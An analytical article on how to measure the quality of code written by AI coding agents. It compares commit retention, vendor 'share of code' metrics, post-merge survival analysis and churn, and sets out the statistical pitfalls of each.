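An agent may commit code without a person deciding that it should. When agents in SWE-chat finished a turn without interruption, their last actions were often version-control commands, such as commit or push. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, summarizing Cursor's usage data, that the share of developers who let agents commit without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in about a month. If an agent writes 500 lines and commits them straight away, retention is 100% even if nobody has read them.

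Acceptance is also hard to interpret in a study of Cursor's users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago. Cursor says in its summary of the study that whether users accept an agent's edits depends on how well the edits match their intent and on their threshold for applying generated code. Sarkar found that acceptance of agent edits was about 6% higher for each standard deviation of additional experience. More experienced developers may give agents better instructions, or they may accept code more readily because they expect to be able to fix it later.

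To separate the two readings, someone would have to measure quality and scrutiny independently of retention. Reviewers could test the code in a random sample of commits from both groups without knowing which group each commit came from. The logging tool could also record whether the developer opened the changed files before committing, how long they kept them open, and whether they ran the program.

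An experiment would give a clearer answer. Developers would use the same agent on similar tasks, and a random half of the tasks would require a review before the commit. If coding efficiency is 65% without the review and 56% with it, developers were keeping code that they would have rejected after a proper review. If it is 65% in both cases, lack of scrutiny probably isn't inflating the figure. Until someone runs this experiment, a rise in retention is not proof that an agent has improved.

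### What distorts the figure

SWE-chat omits sessions in which the developer abandoned all of the agent's work, because developers never commit the logs of those sessions. The lines written in them therefore don't count as discarded, which Baumann and colleagues acknowledge probably makes agents look more efficient than they are. If abandoned sessions contained 10% of all the lines agents wrote, true coding efficiency would be 53.5% instead of 59.4%, and if they contained 20%, it would be 47.5%.

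The share of agent-written code that reaches a commit is unknown. Cursor reports that in June 2026 only about a third of one-turn conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with 12 or more turns. Many of the short conversations were probably questions that needed no code, so the one-third figure doesn't measure abandonment, but it does suggest that a dataset built from commits can miss a lot of activity. Such a dataset may miss more vibe coding than other work, because a developer who dislikes the result has less reason to save any of it when the agent did the whole task than when the developer wrote half of the code.

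A line-by-line comparison may also err in the other direction, treating the agent's code as deleted when a developer has reused it in a different form, for example by moving a function to another file and tidying it up. To see how often this happened, Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. In four it reappeared with few changes, and in another four the committed code somewhat resembled the agent's draft.

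If we count all eight as kept and assume the sample represents deleted lines in general, overall efficiency rises by about 2.4 points, to just under 62%. Even if the true share were 15%, near the upper limit of what a sample of 100 allows, the rise would be only 4.5 points. The audit can't detect cases where a developer learned from the agent's failed attempt and wrote something quite different, but it shows that reworked code distorts the figure fairly little. Abandoned sessions could easily distort it more.

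Only 47.7% of sessions could be matched cleanly to committed code, and the retention figures cover only those sessions. Matching is difficult because one session can lead to several commits, and when several sessions contribute to one commit, it is unclear which lines came from which session. The matched sessions probably involve simpler work on average, since a large feature is more likely to take several sessions and several commits. Retention in the other sessions could be higher or lower than these figures.

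About 16% of all sessions come from a single repository belonging to Entire.io, whose developers built the logging tool and may be unusually good at working with agents. If every session carried equal weight and these developers kept 80% of the agents' code, the figure for everyone else would be about 55.5%. If they kept only 40%, it would be about 63%. Anyone using the overall figure as a benchmark should first recalculate it without that repository to see how much it changes.

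The other developers are volunteers too, and all of them work on public projects. A bank with 20 years of undocumented private code could have a much lower retention rate with the same agent, or a higher one if its developers have less time to review. A company can use the SWE-chat method on its own sessions, but it shouldn't treat 59.4% as a target.

### The rise from 44.3% to 59.4%

Coding efficiency was 44.3% in the April release and had risen by 15.1 points by September. Agents may well have got better, but the two figures also describe different groups of people using a different mix of tools. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%.

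Vibe coding became more common over the same months, which would also raise the overall figure. But at September's rates, even a complete switch from collaborative work to vibe coding would add only 9.1 points. The rest of the increase must come from changes within the groups, such as better models, new users, different projects or less careful checking.

Newer sessions may also have changed more than the two totals suggest, since the September release presumably includes the sessions from April. If those earlier sessions make up 30% of the release and still average 44.3%, the newer ones must average about 66%. A fair test of whether agents improved would follow the same developers on the same projects from month to month, and would also need to measure how carefully they reviewed the code.

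### Vendors' retention measures

Cursor tracks a measure similar to coding efficiency. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz use the name "Keep Rate" for the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals of time. It falls when users fix the code by hand or have to send the agent back to fix it. The post doesn't give any results or the length of the intervals, and a rate after ten minutes would mean something very different from a rate after a month, so we can't compare the Keep Rate with SWE-chat's figures.

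Cursor uses the Keep Rate to compare versions of its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. It deploys two versions to real users over the same period, which avoids much of the trouble with SWE-chat's two releases. Differences in how closely users check the code can still skew the comparison. If one version's more confident summaries of its work lead users to check its code less, its Keep Rate will rise even if the code is no better. Heule and Katz also have a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or of failure, such as pasting in an error message. This helps when the user has noticed a fault.

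Most of the figures that vendors give to customers measure the share of committed code that came from AI, rather than how much AI-written code reached the commit. Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, a data service for large customers, splits the lines in each commit into those from Tab suggestions, those from the agent and the rest. In its sample record, a commit adds 120 lines, of which 50 came from Tab, 40 from the agent and 30 from neither. AI wrote 75% of that commit, but the percentage would be the same whether the agent had written 40 lines in total or 4,000.

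Cursor calculates the number of lines the developer wrote by subtracting the AI lines from the total, so any AI line it fails to recognize counts as the developer's. According to *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a thread on Cursor's forum, automatic formatting can prevent Cursor from matching committed lines to the AI's, and the commit has to be analyzed on the same machine where the AI wrote the code. A team that starts using an automatic formatter could see its AI share fall even if it uses AI as much as before.

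Cognition, which owns the Windsurf code editor, calculates a similar share in bytes, called *Percentage of Code Written*. It divides the new bytes from accepted AI output by the total of those bytes and the ones the developer typed, counting only bytes still present at the commit. Cognition tells customers to expect 85% or more, and often over 95%. These figures are compatible with SWE-chat's much lower 59.4%, because Cognition's measure leaves out code discarded before the commit. If an agent wrote 10,000 lines and 9,000 were discarded, the remaining 1,000 could still make up 95% of the commit.

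This percentage can rise without any improvement in the product, although Cognition says that it can't game the percentage and can raise it only by improving the product. If a developer types 100 bytes and the agent contributes 900, the percentage is 90%. If the agent uses 1,900 bytes to do the same job, the percentage rises to 95%, although the extra code brings no benefit. Documentation counts as well, so long explanatory files also raise the percentage. Changing the definition can have an even larger effect. Windsurf, then still a separate company, began counting its agent's edits in June 2025, and the percentages "increase[d] dramatically overnight". Most customers had previously seen 30% to 50%.

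An older version of the measure credited only lines that the developer had left unchanged. *The Art of Analytics*, from Codeium (later renamed Windsurf), credits the tool with two lines if a developer accepts five and then changes or deletes three. Codeium reported that 44.6% of newly committed code came from its tool unmodified. SWE-chat's 44.3% in April is close to this only by coincidence, because it is a share of the agent's output rather than of the committed code.

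Sourcegraph's *Percentage of code written (PCW) by Cody* has the same name as Cognition's measure but counts code when it enters the editor, before the developer decides what to commit.

The table applies all of these measures to the earlier example, in which an agent wrote 1,000 lines and left 800 in the code, of which 600 reached the commit. It assumes that the developer also typed 150 lines, that all lines are equally long, and that each vendor's tool recognizes the agent's edits.

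| Measure | Divided by | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding efficiency | All lines the agent wrote | At commit | 60% |
| Code survival rate | Agent lines present when the agent finished | At commit | 75% |
| Keep Rate, Heule and Katz | Changes the agent proposed | After fixed intervals | About 60% if checked at commit |
| AI share of a commit, Cursor | All lines added in the commit | At commit | 80% |
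| Percentage of Code Written, Cognition | AI bytes plus typed bytes | At commit, within the session | 80% |
| Percentage of code written, Sourcegraph | All new code inserted in the editor | On insertion | 87% |

A company that uses Cursor can estimate its retention rate from the data service, which also lists the agent edits users accepted, whether or not they committed them. If developers accepted 2,000 lines from the agent in a quarter and their commits contain 1,300 agent lines, the rate is about 65%. This rate leaves out edits users rejected, and some accepted lines will reach a commit only in the next quarter. Cursor warns that the same commit can appear twice if someone amends it, so the company should remove duplicates before dividing.

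## How long merged code survives

Post-merge survival measures how long code lasts after it is merged, which commit retention doesn't cover because it stops at the commit. Most of the code is still there when researchers analyze it, so they don't yet know how long it will last. To account for this, they use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment.

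### When a line's survival starts and ends

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measures how long a line of code survives after its pull request is merged into the project's main branch, the shared version that everyone builds on. Survival ends when a later commit on that branch deletes the line or changes even one character of it.

Rahman and colleagues stopped observing on December 31, 2025. A line that was merged on June 1 and was still unchanged on that date had survived for 213 days. Statisticians call such a line censored, meaning that they know only the minimum time it survived.

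An analyst can't drop the censored lines (those still unchanged when observation ends), because they include the most durable ones. Counting them as permanent is also wrong, because recent code that has had little time to change would look durable.

A Kaplan-Meier curve avoids both errors by using each line only for as long as the analyst can observe it. Suppose a study follows ten lines. Someone changes one on day 10, so nine-tenths survive. On day 30 the data run out for three others, which were merged late, and six remain. Someone changes one of those six on day 40, so five-sixths of them survive. The estimated chance of surviving past day 40 is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75%. Counting the three censored lines as permanent would give 80%, and dropping them would give 71%.

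The general formula is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each day up to t on which any line changed. Here d is the number of lines that changed that day, and n is the number of unchanged lines under observation just before. On a graph, the curve starts at 100% and steps down whenever lines change, so a steep early drop means that people rewrote much of the code soon after the merge.

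The hazard is the chance that a line which has survived until now will change today. The hazard ratio (HR) is the hazard for agent code divided by the hazard for human code. If 1 in 1,000 unchanged human lines changes on a given day, an HR of 1.5 means that 1.5 in 1,000 unchanged agent lines change that day. An HR below 1 means that agent code changes later than human code, and an HR above 1 means that it changes sooner. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are consistent with no difference.

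A hazard ratio (HR) of 0.8 means that, at any given time, surviving agent lines are changed at 80% of the rate of surviving human lines, not that agent code lasts 20% longer. If 30% of human lines change during a study and the HR is 0.8 throughout, about 25% of agent lines change. In a much longer study, nearly all the lines in both groups might change, even though the HR would still be 0.8.

### Agent and human code in the same projects

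Rahman and colleagues tested the concern that agent code is disposable, meaning that projects merge it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They took pull requests from the AIDev dataset, keeping only projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people and had merged work from at least one of the two. The main analysis covers 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories.

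They divided the agents into two groups. Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are classed as human-supervised, because a developer typically starts each task and reviews the result. The other group contains only Cognition's Devin, to which developers hand over whole tasks.

Some projects rewrite their code constantly and others hardly touch it. To keep this from distorting the result, the statistical model compares each line only with lines in the same repository. It also adjusts for the size of the pull request. These are the hazard ratios, with 95% confidence intervals:

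| Compared with human code | Each pull request counts equally | Each line counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20) |
| Human-supervised agents | 0.76 (0.65 to 0.87) | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) |
| Devin | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) | 1.06 (0.65 to 1.71) |

Agent code changes later than human code when each pull request counts equally, and the difference comes from the human-supervised agents. If each line counts equally instead, no difference is statistically significant. The estimate for human-supervised agents changes only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80, but becomes much less certain.

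Rahman and colleagues use an invented example to show why weighting matters. In a repository with 100 human pull requests, one adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever changes. If every line counts equally, 91% of the lines have changed (10,000 of 10,990), and human code looks short-lived. Weighting every pull request equally lowers the figure to 1%, which makes human code look very stable.

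Both percentages are correct. The 91% is the share of added code that people rewrote, while the 1% reflects what happened to a typical contribution. The real data are nearly as lopsided, since one pull request supplied about 42% of Devin's lines. By the end of 2025, 23.6% of Devin's lines had changed, weighting each line equally, or 38.0%, weighting each pull request equally.

The advantage of agent code also took time to appear. With pull requests weighted equally, the hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then to day 90, and 0.65 afterwards, so a two-week churn figure would not have shown the advantage. Over the first 90 days, agent lines stayed unchanged for only 0.8 days longer on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

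Better code is only one possible reason for the difference. Adjusting the statistical model for which files the agents worked on removes about a quarter of the difference. For example, human-supervised agents wrote more test code, which tends to stay unchanged for longer.

The gap between Devin and the other agents may have more to do with when people used them than with how closely people supervised them. The median merge date was June 18, 2025, for the human-supervised agents' pull requests, but April 9 for people's and for Devin's. Among pull requests merged from mid-May onwards, Devin's code also changed later than human code, with a hazard ratio of 0.61.

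### Nine choices and 88 results

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same researchers tested how much such results depend on the method. They identified nine choices that anyone studying merged code has to make, and varied them on the same set of pull requests.

| Choice | Alternatives | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| How to follow a line | By its identity, through moves and renames, or by its line number | Line numbers produced about twice as many recorded changes |
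| Which files to keep | With or without generated and third-party files | Both agent groups' HRs were below 0.4 with them and about 0.9 without |
| What to count | Lines, pull requests or blocks of consecutive lines | Devin's HR was 0.90, 1.19 or 1.56 |
| What counts as a change | Any edit, or only a change to the code's structure | The HR for human-supervised agents within repositories was 0.81 or 0.72, and only the second was significant |
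| How to tell why code changed | Keywords or language models | Only keywords suggested that Devin's code changed for different reasons |
| Which code to compare | Code in all repositories together, or only within each one | Devin's HR was 0.90 or 1.06 |
| How to calculate uncertainty | Treat lines as independent, or group them by repository | Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 analyses or in 3 |
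| How long to follow the code | At least five months or at least eight | Devin's HR was 0.90 or 1.70 |
| How to tell who changed the code | The commit's author alone, or credited co-authors too | People made 87.7% or 83.7% of the commits that changed agent code |

Some of these alternatives are less accurate. If a developer inserts a line at the top of a file, every line below it gets a new number, and a tracker that relies on line numbers can record the shift as a change. One of the researchers checked about 300 lines by hand. Of the changes recorded by line number, 36% were real, compared with 99% when the tracker followed the line itself.

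Generated files can distort survival rates because software often rebuilds them in full, which counts every line as changed. In this dataset, 96% of the generated and third-party lines came from human pull requests, most of them from one file. Including these lines raised the share of human lines that changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, which made agent code look far more durable by comparison.

The definition of a change is harder to settle. Nearly a fifth of the edits to a line's content altered only its spacing, which is a good reason to ignore minor edits. The structural definition does this, but it also ignores changes to values. If a developer changes a discount from 10% to 20%, the code's structure stays the same, so the edit doesn't count even though it changes what customers pay.

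Rahman and colleagues then combined the choices that affect survival in every way the data allowed. This produced 88 analyses, which they call specifications, 44 for the human-supervised agents and 44 for Devin. Half of each group compared code across all repositories, and the other half only within each repository.

Code from human-supervised agents changed later than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses, showed no significant difference in 19 and changed sooner in one. The hazard ratio was below 1, which indicates later changes, in 42 of the analyses. The two exceptions both measured blocks of lines and used the inaccurate line-number tracker.

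To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers randomly shuffled the "agent" and "human" labels on the pull requests 500 times. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave as many results in the agents' favor as the real labels did.

Most of this evidence comes from Copilot. Within repositories, its hazard ratio was 0.65 (interval 0.46 to 0.95), while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. Agents working under a developer's supervision may therefore not all produce equally durable code.

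### Why Devin's result depends on the error calculation

In the follow-up, one developer restyled 128 lines of Devin's code in a single commit to satisfy a project's automatic formatting check. A statistical model that treats lines as independent counts that one decision as 128 pieces of evidence that Devin's code doesn't last.

The alternative is to cluster the errors by repository, because lines in the same project often change together. Clustering doesn't change the HR but can greatly widen the interval. When each line counted equally across all repositories, Devin's HR was 0.90, with an interval of 0.88 to 0.91 if lines were treated as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering. The narrower interval looks like firm evidence that Devin's code lasts longer, but the wider one means the code might change at anywhere from less than half the human rate to almost twice it.

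The same thing happened throughout the 88 analyses. Across repositories, Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when lines were treated as independent. Clustering by repository reduced the number to three, and about a third of the shuffles produced at least that many significant results.

When lines of code were treated as independent, 11 of the 22 within-repository analyses found a statistically significant result that Devin's code lasted longer, and seven found one that it changed sooner. The analyses all describe the same code, so these conflicting results show that this assumption overstates the strength of the evidence. After accounting for clustering, none of the 22 results was significant.

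This doesn't establish that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 repositories had both, so the study could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

The eight-month requirement also shows how easily a few pull requests can decide the result. It excluded 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the largest, which had added 36,537 lines that people rarely changed, and Devin's HR rose from 0.90 to 1.70. When Rahman and colleagues excluded the same pull requests but followed the rest for only five months, the HR was 1.72, so almost all of the change came from the exclusions rather than the longer observation.

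### Why other studies reach different verdicts

Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, as closely as the data allowed. Each study's main result either changed when they altered one design choice or could not be compared directly.

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) checked whether the lines added by the first commit in each pull request were still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. People's commits kept all their added lines more often than those of any of the five agents, though the differences were small.

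This need not conflict with the finding that agent code lasts longer, because three weeks is too short for that advantage to appear. The measure also counts a commit as surviving only if none of its lines change. If each line independently has a 1% chance of changing, a ten-line commit has a 90% chance of surviving, but a 100-line commit has a 37% chance. An agent that makes larger commits will therefore score lower even if its lines last just as long.

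Rahman and colleagues could not identify each pull request's first commit, so they applied the design to individual lines. After three weeks, 96.1% of Copilot's lines and 93.2% of Codex's were unchanged, compared with 91.7% of human lines, 88.6% of Devin's, 81.8% of Claude Code's and 77.2% of Cursor's. When they compared code only within the same repositories, only Copilot's code differed significantly from human code, and it lasted longer.

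Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, reached a more favorable verdict, particularly on Claude Code. He followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and counted later commits to the file that each had changed most. His churn figure is

churn = 100 × later commits to that file ÷ lines changed in the pull request

Median churn was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. The formula divides by the size of the pull request, so larger pull requests tend to score lower. Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines, and the human median was 52. If three later commits touch the main file in each case, churn is 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for the person. When Kraishan did not divide by size, the difference was negligible.

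Kraishan also found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. A revert undoes an earlier change, so it is a worse sign than an ordinary edit. But he identified reverts from the messages on later commits to the same file, so some of the reverts he counted could presumably have undone a different change.

When Rahman and colleagues calculated Kraishan's churn figure on their own data, Copilot again had less churn than people, but Claude Code no longer did. After they accounted for differences between repositories, no agent differed significantly from people.

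Of the other three designs, the one in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) again showed no significant overall difference between agent and human code on the new data. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked specifically at follow-up fixes, but Rahman and colleagues could not reproduce that work. The fifth study, by Sawada and colleagues, deals partly with who maintains the code.

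### Who changes agents' code

Sawada and colleagues found that people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents had created. Rahman and colleagues got 88.2% with a similar design. People made most of the changes however the researchers counted them, so a company that adopts agents should still expect its developers to maintain the code.

When an agent changed agent-written code, the code was nearly always its own. Devin typically changed its own code within three days of the merge, and Copilot after about six weeks.

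Rahman and colleagues read 20 of these commits by each agent. Fourteen of Devin's continued the original work, either finishing the same feature or doing the next in a series of similar tasks. Only six of Copilot's did. The samples are small, but they suggest that early changes to Devin's code often happen because the job was still in progress rather than because the first part was faulty.

### How to run a survival study

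A company can calculate survival from its own project history. These steps would avoid the main errors that Rahman and colleagues found:

1. **Compare code within repositories.** In the weave project, 17% of the human-supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of people's. In mini-qr the figures were 73% and 1%. Averaging across projects hides such differences, and a company with several projects should report each one.
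2. **Follow the line itself.** The version-control tool Git can trace a line forward through moves and renames with `git blame --reverse -M -C`. The analyst should then confirm that the commit it identifies really changed the line.
3. **Exclude generated and third-party files.** Folders such as `dist`, `vendor` and `node_modules` are a good start, along with minified files.
4. **State the weighting.** To make pull requests count equally, give each line a weight of one divided by the number of lines in its pull request. Report the result with and without this weighting, and the share of lines that came from the largest pull requests.
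5. **Compare code from the same period.** If most of the agent code is from June and most of the human code is from April, a reorganization of the project in May will affect mainly the human code. Check too whether a minimum follow-up period excludes any very large pull requests.
6. **Cluster errors by repository.** One way is to draw whole repositories at random, with replacement, and recalculate the HR several hundred times. With only a handful of repositories even this is unreliable, and the company should describe its own code without claiming a general difference between agents and people.
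7. **Validate the labels.** Someone should check by hand a sample of the labels that show who wrote the code and, if the study uses them, those that show why it changed.

Bad labels in the last step can create a finding by themselves. Rahman and colleagues used keywords in commit messages to classify why people had changed the code, and "auth" indicated security work. When they let keywords match parts of words, "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. The share of changes to agent code that counted as preventive work, such as testing and security, rose from 3.9% to 29.7%.

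In the follow-up, Rahman and colleagues tested more careful keyword rules against 618 commits that one of the researchers had labeled by hand. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the rules scored only 0.38. Three language models scored about 0.70, close to the 0.68 between two human raters. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers estimated that about a quarter of the commits that changed the code were defect fixes, for both agent-written and human-written code.

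### What long survival can mean

These results describe agents from 2025, and newer versions may behave differently. Updating the study is difficult because projects also switch agents. In the first half of 2026, Devin opened pull requests in only six of the 215 repositories. The data also leave out code that projects refused to merge, so they describe the agents' better work.

We also can't be sure who wrote each line. AIDev credits a pull request to an agent based on signals such as a branch name or a bot account. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged agent pull requests and found that the agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them. In about a quarter of those, a person had too. Removing the pull requests that people turned out to have written hardly changed the hazard ratio.

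In the follow-up, an estimated 5.5% of the human group's pull requests showed signs of AI use that AIDev had missed, and nobody can detect AI use that left no trace. The comparison is therefore between code openly credited to agents and ordinary development, some of which involves AI.

The more basic limit is that a change to code doesn't by itself show that the code was bad. Developers change good code to add features, and they may leave code alone because it is sound, because the program never runs it, or because it is so confusing that they are afraid to change it.

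How long merged code survives seems to depend more on which file it is in than on the code itself. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which of the files that agents had worked on would change later. Given one file that changed and one that didn't, a model that used the words in the code picked the one that changed 70% of the time. A simpler model that used only each file's size and how often it had changed recently was right 78% of the time. Before treating long survival as a sign of quality, a company should at least check whether the code runs in normal use and whether its tests would fail if the code were wrong.

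## Churn in a repository's history

Churn is the share of new lines that someone soon changes or deletes. A company can calculate it from its project history within weeks, whereas survival analysis needs months of data.

Say a team adds 10,000 lines in a month and revises 500 of them within two weeks. Churn is 500 / 10,000, or 5%. The team then adopts coding agents and adds 30,000 lines a month, of which it revises 1,200 within two weeks. Churn is now 1,200 / 30,000, or 4%. The rate has fallen by a fifth, but the team is revising 2.4 times as much new code as before.

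The rate shows that a typical new line is less likely to need early revision, but the team has more rework to do in total. A company will miss that increase if it reports only the rate and not the count.

### How the counting rules change churn

A longer time window can only raise churn. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) groups revised lines by their age at revision. In 2023, 71% of revised lines were less than two weeks old, and another 9% were less than a month old. Extending the window from two weeks to a month would have raised the 2023 churn count by about 13%.

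Very recent code can make churn look too low, and it can also distort survival studies. The analyst should leave out any line that has not yet been in the project for the full window.

Moved lines can have a much larger effect. If a developer writes a 300-line routine on Monday and moves it to another file on Thursday, a simple comparison of the files shows 300 lines deleted and 300 added. Churn is then 300 / 600, or 50%, although the developer rewrote nothing. Churn is zero if the analyst's software recognizes the move.

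The churn rate also depends on the denominator. GitClear's *Coding on Copilot* divides churned lines by all changed lines, including deleted and moved ones. For 2023, that gives 2,952,912 churned lines out of 53,444,702, or 5.5%. Dividing by the 22,626,714 added lines instead gives 13.1%. With GitClear's denominator, a team can also lower its churn rate by deleting old code. If it churns 500 of 10,000 changed lines, its rate is 5%, and deleting another 10,000 lines from an abandoned feature lowers that to 2.5%.

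Churn also depends on when code enters the history. GitClear counts a line only after someone has pushed it to the shared repository. A developer who rewrites a routine five times therefore adds churn only if they push the earlier drafts. As developers let agents commit without a manual step, more drafts may enter the history, and churn may rise even if the finished code is the same. Some teams combine all of a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which keeps the drafts out of the main branch, so an analyst who reads only that branch will find less churn.

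### Churn and defects before AI

Researchers studied churn long before coding assistants existed. The best-known study is *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), by Nagappan and Ball of Microsoft Research. They tested whether the amount of change in each component of Windows Server 2003 predicted that component's defect density, the number of defects for a given amount of code.

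The raw number of changed lines was a poor predictor of faults. Relative measures, such as changed lines divided by the component's total lines, did much better. This makes sense because a 2,000-line change is major in a component of 4,000 lines but routine in one of 200,000. Together, the relative measures distinguished fault-prone components from the rest with 89% accuracy.

Nagappan and Ball measured churn differently from modern dashboards, so their result doesn't prove that churn on a dashboard predicts defects, although people sometimes cite it as proof. They counted all the code that developers had added or changed, whether or not anyone revised it again soon afterwards. A component full of new code that nobody has touched since has high churn by their definition and none by the two-week definition.

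The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the opening example, the team's two-week churn falls from 5% to 4% after it adopts agents. The lines it adds or revises each month rise from 10,500 to 31,200. If its codebase has 300,000 lines, that is a rise from 3.5% of the codebase to 10.4%. By the older measure, the team has more reason to worry about defects. We can't say how much more, because Nagappan and Ball compared components of a single product written by people.

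### GitClear's figures

Most claims that AI has increased churn go back to GitClear, which sells software that measures developers' work. Its report *Coding on Copilot* recommends such tools, "including GitClear", for detecting the problems it describes, so the company benefits when managers worry about code quality. GitClear published its raw counts and database queries with the report, so readers can at least check the arithmetic.

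Harding and Kloster analyzed 153 million lines of code changed between 2020 and 2023. About two-thirds came from companies that had agreed to share anonymized data, and the rest from open-source projects. Harding and Kloster counted a line as churned if someone reverted or substantially revised it within two weeks after it was pushed.

They also tracked two signs of how developers reuse code. A moved line is one that a developer cuts from one place and pastes unchanged into another file or function. Developers often do this when they reorganize code so that several features can share it. A copied line appears with identical content in more than one file or function within a single commit. Copying can cause trouble later, because a developer who fixes a fault in one copy may not know about the others.

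The later figures below come from LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), a slide deck with GitClear's data for 2022 and 2025. All figures are shares of changed lines.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2022, later slides | 2025, later slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| Moved | 25.0% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 20.6% | 6.9% |
| Copied | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 16.9% |

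The fall in moved code and the rise in copied code are large, and the 2022 figures for both are nearly the same in the two sources. The churn figures are less consistent. Churn for 2022 is 4.0% in the report but 3.3% in the slides, which don't explain the difference. By 2025, churn had risen 55% from the slides' 2022 figure but only 28% from the report's. The 2025 figure is also lower than the report's figure for 2023. GitClear may have changed its sample or its rules, so joining the two series into one line on a chart could be misleading.

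The best-known churn figure, 7.1% for 2024, is a projection. Harding and Kloster asked an OpenAI model to fit a quadratic curve to the figures for 2022 and 2023. Two points are too few to determine a quadratic curve, and the projection repeats the previous year's increase of about 1.6 percentage points. Larridin, another software vendor, later presented 7.1% on its blog as the churn GitClear had found in 2025.

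GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the analysis to 211 million changed lines, from January 2020 to December 2024. Its summary reports that churn rose again and that copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* instead dates the same 211 million lines to 2021–2025 and reports that copied code reached 18%, compared with 16.9% in the slides.

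In 2026, GitClear and GitKraken, which makes tools for working with Git, published a study of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication rose 81%, moved code fell 70%, and revisions to code untouched for over a year fell 74%. The duplication figure isn't comparable with the copied lines in the table, because this study counted blocks of at least five consecutive repeated lines. LeadDev gives no figure for churn, but quotes William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, as saying that it had increased "only somewhat". GitClear's evidence is now much stronger for duplication and the decline in moved code than for churn.

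### Whether AI caused the rise

Harding and Kloster report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and the use of Copilot. They calculated it from only four years of data, and the figures for Copilot use were rough estimates: none in 2020 and 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Anything else that was low at first and rose sharply in 2023 would correlate with churn about as well.

The bigger problem is that the report's data don't show which lines AI wrote. If AI wrote 10% of the changed lines in 2023 and churn in all other code stayed at its 2021 rate of 3.6%, about 23% of the AI's lines would have had to churn to bring the overall rate to 5.5%. That is more than six times the rate for other code. If AI wrote 30% of the lines, the figure would be 10%. The 30% estimate for Copilot came from a survey of how many developers used such tools, and the share of lines those tools wrote was presumably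 lower. AI may have caused some of the increase, but the churn rates needed for it to have caused all of it seem too high.

The sample also grew between 2020 and 2023, from 497 repositories to 1,294 and from about 12,800 people committing code to 21,700. If the added projects were younger, or their developers pushed drafts more often, churn would have risen even without AI. Many software companies also cut staff in 2022 and 2023, which can leave people revising code they don't know well.

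Comparing agent and human code line by line avoids much of this uncertainty. When Rahman and colleagues did this for code from 2025, they found almost no difference in churn in the first 14 days after a merge. Their data begin at the merge, so the comparison could have missed extra churn in drafts. The agents were also newer than the assistants people used in 2023. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that AI-written code has higher churn.

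### Why heavy AI users churn more

GitClear later obtained usage data from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, and could then compare developers by how much they used AI. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) covers 2,172 developer-weeks from commercial teams between September and December 2025. Harding measures durable output with Diff Delta, GitClear's own score for lasting, substantial changes to code.

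| Weekly average | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Durable output | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Churned lines per 100 points of output | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |

The last row, calculated from the other two, is the most informative. Regular users churned more than nine times as many lines as non-users but also produced over four times as much durable code, so they churned a little over twice as much for the same output. Power users churned about 1.4 times as much as non-users for the same output, though Harding warns that there were few power users.

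Harding doesn't think AI accounts for most of the fourfold gap in output between regular AI users and non-users. Senior engineers and people at startups tend to adopt AI early, and the median startup developer already produces 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. Developers also use AI more in weeks when they have fewer meetings and more time to program. Regular users' output was only about 25% higher than their own a year earlier.

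The same differences between people could explain much of the gap in churn. Someone building a prototype at a startup will probably rewrite more code than someone maintaining a bank's payment system, with or without AI. GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect*, a promotional page for the study, nevertheless advertises a "9X Code Churn Increase". The word "increase" suggests that the same developers churned more code after they adopted AI, but the ninefold figure compares different developers.

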